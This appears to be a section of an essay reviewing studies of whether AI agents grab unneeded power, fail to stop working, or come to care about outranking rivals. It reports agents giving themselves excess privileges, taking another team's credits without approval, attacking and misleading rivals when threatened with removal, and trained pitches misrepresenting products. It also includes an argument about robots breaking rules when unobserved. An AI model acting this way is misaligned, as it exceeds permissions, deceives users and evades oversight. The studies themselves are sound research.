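A model may act differently with real tools than its written answers about a scenario suggest. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models administrators of a Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as creating a user who can only read certain files. For each job, it compared the access and resources the model took with the minimum the job required. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access, for example, would exceed that minimum.

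Across 2,800 tasks, an automated judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent per model, and the average score for acquiring unneeded resources was about 0.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started on later jobs in the list without waiting for instructions, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to confusion. When they told the same model to expand its privileges, the judge flagged every run, so the judge can detect at least blatant cases.

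Models that took 16 to 20 turns on a task sought power in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for those that finished within five turns. If they sought extra access to solve a hard problem, they did so before their need was met, so it is not a sign of insatiability. But seeking power also takes turns, which could account for part of the difference.

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as if it had a target. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. Opus then often checked its pass rate and went back to repair earlier failures if the rate was below 70 percent. An agent trying to pass as many tests as possible would have had the same reason to repair failures at 75 percent.

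In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied agents that could complete a job by breaking a rule. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the agent could either request more or take another team's credits without that team's approval. Ten models took forbidden or otherwise suspect shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points.

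We would expect that increase from planning. The agents took resources mainly when they could not finish without them, whereas an agent that was fond of credits should want them even when the official route is open. Both studies suggest that agents rarely acquire more than they need in ordinary office work. But the tasks were short, and Azarm and colleagues point out that 25 turns per task may be too few for such behavior to develop. An agent that manages a company's accounts for months would have many more chances to build up a surplus.

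### Whether agents notice that they are done

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied when coding agents stop if nobody sets a limit. The agents wrote programs to play games such as *StarCraft II* and could keep testing and improving the programs indefinitely. In 91 percent of sessions on a simple dungeon game, the game with the most data, the agent never produced a result showing that the task was essentially solved. The stopping point in these sessions depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically stopped after reading about 102,000 tokens (word fragments) of new text, and GPT-5.6-sol after about 1.3 million.

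Each model behaved as if it had a usual amount of work to do before stopping, like the people who earned chocolates until they were tired. Much of that work achieved little. On average, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score in the first 25% to 40% of a session.

However, agents that saw their program win nearly every test stopped earlier than the others, usually after some further polishing. This is the best evidence here that language-model agents can treat a goal as finished without being told to. But they were improving a program rather than collecting money, and a perfect score is a natural stopping point that a bank balance lacks.

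Agents that look things up seem worse at stopping. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept consulting sources whose results they had judged useless. The researchers tried several ways to make them stop, including telling them about a limit of eight actions. Agents facing a source that never worked treated the limit as an amount to use up, typically answering at the eighth action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these agents answered at the sixteenth, made about twice as many queries and were right no more often.

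Permission to answer without evidence made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop sooner, but often too soon. On 55 percent of the questions where a source started working after three failures, the model answered before it had seen any real result. No model that decided for itself when to stop did as well as agents whose software enforced a stopping rule. These were mostly small models, so stronger ones may follow such instructions better.

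A target can keep an agent going if the agent sets it itself. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested models on slot machines and investment choices. Models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes. In one investment run, GPT-4o mini had $70 left, and its output cited a need to recover from a loss and set a target of $100. Like the saver with a rising target, it always had a finite target, but that target gave it a reason to continue. Because the target followed a loss, this case is closer to a gambler chasing losses than to a rich person who wants more.

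Telling agents about diminishing returns has helped only somewhat. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence explaining the benefit of balancing the two goods, the models did better, but some runs still ended up pursuing only one good. GPT-4o mini, for example, put everything into the second good from step 6 despite the hint.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest changing the training instead. If training simply adds rewards together, 1,076 of one good and 154 of the other earns the same reward as 615 of each, since both total 1,230. With a logarithmic reward for each good, the even split earns clearly more. They have not tested whether models trained this way would keep their balance in long tasks. A logarithmic reward also keeps rising as the agent gets more, so it would teach an agent to spread its efforts but not to stop. To teach stopping, the reward has to level off or fall once the agent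 has enough. The agent also has to keep responding to the reward, which the two small models often failed to do when they had two targets to track.

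## Whether AI would care about standing above others

A reward that levels off can teach an agent to stop at 100 units, but it won't help if the agent wants more units than its neighbor. Premise 3 of the transfer argument is that reinforcement training supplies no evolved drive to have more than others. That is true almost by definition, since AI agents did not evolve, but something else might give them a motive that works the same way.

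An agent has a comparative motive if it will give something up to rank higher than others, even when its rank brings it nothing else. Many agents that compete hard do not have this motive, because they compete for a prize.

### Byrnes's case for the premise

Byrnes defends something close to premise 3 in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. The argument depends on Approval Reward, the innate pleasure people take in others' good opinion, which programmers would have to deliberately write into an AI.

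Simply rewarding good behavior would not have the same effect as Approval Reward. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, so it would break them whenever it was sure that nobody was looking. Approval Reward differs because it also responds to thoughts, such as imagining a friend's disapproval when alone. Nearly all reward functions in AI research respond only to what the agent does and what happens around it.

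Language models may be an exception, because they imitate people who have Approval Reward, but Byrnes does not expect them to lead to human-level AI. A commenter on the essay objected that companies will probably keep choosing systems no more dangerous than language models, because products that are hard to steer sell badly. If so, what models learn from human text matters more than what reinforcement learning would produce from scratch.

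The argument also allows for an agent that seeks admiration because it is useful, and Byrnes grants that people can pursue prestige this way. He thinks evolution made approval rewarding in itself because people plan poorly and would otherwise neglect their reputations. A better planner could seek admiration only while it helped.

### Being admired and ranking first

Even an agent with Approval Reward might not care about its rank. Suppose users rate two AI assistants from 0 to 10, and both have a 7. The first assistant can share its notes, which would raise its own rating to 9 and the other's to 10, or hide the other's best work, which would leave its own rating at 7 and lower the other's to 3. It should share if it wants approval, because 9 is better than 7, and hide the work only if it wants to rank first.

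In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes discusses which human drives programmers might copy into AI. He would consider including approval and sympathy, but would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and in picking fights. He doesn't want AI to seek status either.

Wanting approval can be dangerous even without a desire to outrank anyone. Byrnes worries that a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Such an AI would never have enough admiration. He also considers a more hopeful possibility, that an AI might care how it would look to someone it cannot brainwash, just as people can take pride in how they would look to a cartoon character. He has not decided which tendency would be stronger in a very powerful AI.

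### Rivalry learned from human text

Human text is full of envy, boasting and contests for promotion. A model that learns to predict it learns when people compete and when they don't. We would therefore expect the model to act competitively when a prompt resembles a situation in which people care about rank, and less so when it doesn't. This resemblance should matter more than whether rank brings the model any reward.

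*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles with one of Google's language models. Over five simulated days, the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories. In some runs, they also went on a first date each day and saw something their date was wearing, such as a Rolex. Status goods made up 35 percent of purchases in those runs, compared with 21 percent in runs without dates.

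With invented brands, status goods still made up 29 percent of purchases with dates and 18 percent without, which suggests the agents weren't buying them just because training text describes Rolex and Chanel as prestigious. Rising prices were not the attraction either, since the share rose to 48 percent when the researchers kept sellers from raising prices.

Cross and colleagues attribute the results to imitation. An agent sees what people like itself wear, talks about it and later buys it. Such imitation doesn't require a wish to be ahead, and perhaps not even a wish for approval, since the dates, 86 percent of which included talk of fashion, also put handbags and watches into the agents' memories. The experiment does not show whether an agent would rather own the only Rolex in town or have everyone own one.

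*The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), an experiment with human participants, comes closer to separating these motives. Participants could spend some of the money they earned on digital decals, which had no material value but were visible to other players. They spent more when the others knew who they were than when everyone was anonymous. But they rarely spent just enough to beat a particular person, as someone aiming for a specific rank would. Researchers could give AI agents the same choices, though a model that behaved the same way might only be imitating people.

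Prompts can produce much fiercer rivalry. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues had four leading models of the time debate questions as a group. One prompt described a zero-sum game with a single winner and warned that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored the debaters for boasting, flattery, attacks on one another and inflammatory language. On open-ended research questions, the combined score rose from 0.25 in an ordinary debate to 1.15 with this prompt. On persuasive essays, it rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and the share of factual claims that held up fell by about half.

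The models hardly competed without the threat, so the experiment gives little sign that they have a lasting motive to compete. Under the threat, they had a reason to win unrelated to enjoying victory. Adding a judge who commented fairly on the quality of the proposals lowered the two scores to 0.55 and 0.71. It would be useful to announce halfway through that everyone will stay and see whether the attacks stop.

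### Would a language model pay to be ahead?

Experiments that let a model give up points to get ahead of a peer test the motive more directly. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a choice among four options, each of which assigned points to the model and to a peer. The model could revise its choice after hearing whether it was ahead or behind, and again after being told what the peer had supposedly chosen. The experiment used three sets of options, with 896 conversations for each.

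In one set, GPT-5-mini could choose option A, which gave it 5 points and the peer 7, or option B, which gave it 4 and the peer 2. It chose B, giving up a point, and said that A would leave it "worse off comparatively".

This could be a wish to lead, but a dislike of inequality would also explain it. In a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person's utility is their own payoff, minus α (alpha) times the amount by which they are behind, minus β (beta) times the amount by which they are ahead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to study models, and gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.25, the choices in two of the sets come out as follows:

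| Set | Option | Own points | Peer's points | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 5 | 7 | 3.4 |
| First | B | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Second | A | 5 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Second | B | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Second | C | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Someone with these values would choose B in the first set, as GPT-5-mini did, even though they would rather not be ahead. They would never choose C in the second set, but Llama-4-Maverick moved toward options like C, giving up its own points to take more from the peer. This is the study's best evidence for a comparative motive, or at least for something like spite.

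However, the instructions presented the game as a 100-point evaluation alongside another model, so a model could reasonably treat the lead as the goal. The study's labels are also less informative than the choices. In the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Small both reliably chose B, yet the study describes Mistral as cooperative and suggests that Claude's ethical explanations mask competitiveness. One part of the envy score is supposed to measure how much a model favors itself, but its formula gives 0 to a model that takes the full 5 points and 0.125 to one that takes 4.

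Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires designed for humans. GPT-5-mini averaged between 6.27 and 6.73 on a 7-point scale of distress at being outperformed, depending on the rival. A model trained on many descriptions of envy could give these answers even if it would give up nothing for a higher rank.

A standard test of social preferences gives a calmer picture. One of its questions fixes a person's own payoff at 85 points and lets them set someone else's anywhere from 15 to 85. A purely selfish person is indifferent, while a competitive one chooses 15. From six such questions, the test computes an angle:

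angle = arctan((other's average payoff − 50) / (own average payoff − 50))

Someone who allocates an average of 85 points to each person has an angle of 45 degrees. Someone who keeps 85 and gives the other person 15 has an angle of −45 degrees. Any angle below about −12 degrees counts as competitive on the test.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gave this test to eight models, including GPT-5.4. Every model's average fell between 8 and 37 degrees, so none was competitive on average. But the scores were unstable. GPT-5.4 looked selfish when choosing for itself and generous when predicting what a participant would choose, and reversing the order of the options also changed its score.

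The scores did not predict how the models played a game in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or passing it on. But when Saponara and colleagues assigned a model the answers of a more generous person, it usually grabbed the pot less often. The models could act out different social preferences on request, which is weak evidence that they had stable ones of their own. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning, so longer deliberation might lead to different choices.

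Some behavior that looks spiteful probably isn't an attempt to get ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. Some punished the highest contributor from the first round. In games of this kind, everyone shares the fund equally, so the highest contributor already has the least money, and punishing them is a poor way to become the richest. The agents also showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished, so revenge is an unlikely explanation too.

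Imitation is particularly hard to rule out in familiar games. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that prompts inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject unfair offers more often, as earlier research had found in people. The paper suggests that models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

None of these experiments distinguishes a model that wants to be ahead from one that imitates people who do. A better experiment would use an unfamiliar game, avoid any mention of competition and compare the same model before and after reinforcement training. If only the later version gave something up to be ahead, and kept doing so when a lead brought no further benefit, training on human text alone would be a poor explanation for the behaviour.

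### When training compares answers

Much of the training that follows imitation compares answers. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, or score several answers to the same question and compare each score with the group's average. Training a model this way doesn't by itself show that the model learns to care about rank.

Suppose a model writes three answers to a question about gardening:

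| Answer | Score | Score minus the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 3 |

Training makes answers like C more likely and answers like A less likely. Only the differences between the scores matter, since 12, 15 and 18 would give the same numbers in the last column. But the same model wrote all three answers, and it didn't see the other two when it wrote C, so it has no rival whose position it could compare with its own.

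Sabotaging one of the answers would not help the model either. If A scored −1, the average would fall to 4 and C would be 4 above it instead of 3. But A would be 5 below, so training would push harder against writing answers like A. A person who wanted to outrank two colleagues would be unhappy with a three-way tie, but if all three answers scored 8, every number in the last column would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from this group.

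Training on ranked pairs of answers has a similar effect. The model learns to write answers that people prefer, which may include flattery. That is closer to a learned wish for approval than to a wish for rank, because the comparisons don't teach the model to mind when another model is praised. The wish can outlast the reward, since a model with frozen weights will go on flattering users whose reactions no longer train it.

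*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied this kind of training to sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a small model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning pitch and discarded the other. After a Llama model was trained with one version of this method, its pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56 percent of comparisons, and real people preferred them about as often. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent.

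The side effects were larger on social media, but also less consistent. Disinformation in one Qwen model's posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while in Llama's it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. El and Zou present these side effects as the harm of competing for an audience, but the model saw only the product when it wrote a pitch, and both of the pitches being compared were its own. It learned to persuade customers, sometimes dishonestly, but El and Zou did not test whether it wanted to outrank anyone.

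### Games and markets with real rivals

A comparative motive is more likely to form when an agent can observe a rival and affect how well the rival does. In a game where two players divide 10 points, each point for one is a point less for the other. An agent trained only on such games might learn to get as many points as it can, or to get more points than its opponent. Both goals lead to the same moves, just as opening chests and collecting keys did when keys were scarce.

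A game where both players can gain can show whether a trained agent learned to maximize its own points or to beat its opponent. Suppose the agent can have 8 points while its opponent gets 9, or 6 points while its opponent gets 4. It should take the 8 if it learned to maximize points, and the 6 if it learned to win. Training the agent on both this kind of game and zero-sum games, and rewarding only its own points, should make it less likely to learn to put winning first.

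Rank could also gain value as the bell did, if a reward regularly followed being ahead. If the designers then stopped rewarding leads, an agent that was still learning would soon lose interest in them. An agent with frozen weights might keep giving up points for a lead that no longer brought a reward. An agent that sought the lead only because it had worked out that leads were rewarded would stop as soon as it learned of the change.

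This complicates the transfer argument. Even if premise 3 is true, an agent could come to care about rank through the learning process in premise 2. Skinner's explanation of money would apply to winning if winning came before many different rewards. An agent with no evolved drive to compare itself with others would then behave somewhat like a person who has one.

Training in ordinary markets is less likely than training in games like Go to make an AI care about standing above others. If a company rewards an AI sales agent for profit, the agent gains from taking a rival's customers, but it also gains if the whole market doubles and the rival prospers too. Its reward would depend on rank only if the company added something like a bonus for being the largest seller.

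There is little evidence on this route. None of the experiments above trained an agent to beat others, stopped rewarding it for doing so and then tested whether it would still give up other rewards to stay ahead. The case for a lasting motive relies mostly on analogy with the agents that collected useless keys and shields.

### When a designer rewards relative standing

A designer can also put the comparison directly into the reward, for instance by setting an agent's reward to its own score minus the average score of the others. A prompt can have a similar effect on a language model. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gave some simulated leaders a competitive personality, which meant raising their own reward while lowering the group's. We expect such a personality to disappear when the prompt is removed, unless later training reinforces it.

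Training can install a preference more permanently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) adjusted a language model's weights to give it chosen attitudes to financial risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. They did not try to install a preference about rank, but their success makes it plausible that a developer could.

Designers may have innocent reasons to reward relative results. Comparing a trading agent with the market removes the luck that all traders share, as in Rayo and Becker's example of employee bonuses. If the market gains 6 percent, an investment that returns 7 percent scores 1 and one that returns 5 percent scores −1. Subtracting the market's gain does not change which investment is better, as long as the agent is too small to affect the market.

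The comparison starts to affect behavior when the agent can influence the others. If its reward is its lead over one rival, the agent gains as much by making the rival lose 3 points as by earning 3 itself. A prize for first place can also make an agent reckless. Suppose its rival has earned 5 percent, and the agent can either take a certain 4 percent or accept a gamble with equal chances of gaining 8 percent and losing 10 percent. The agent can finish first only by gambling, even though the gamble loses 1 percent on average.

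A reward of this kind comes closest to an innate comparative drive. As long as it stays in place, being ahead keeps earning reward, so further experience gives the agent no reason to lose interest. If the designer removes it, the agent is left with a learned value, which fades if the agent is still learning and otherwise persists. A designer who only wants a fair measure of skill could avoid much of the danger by comparing the agent with other agents' recorded results, which the agent cannot make worse.
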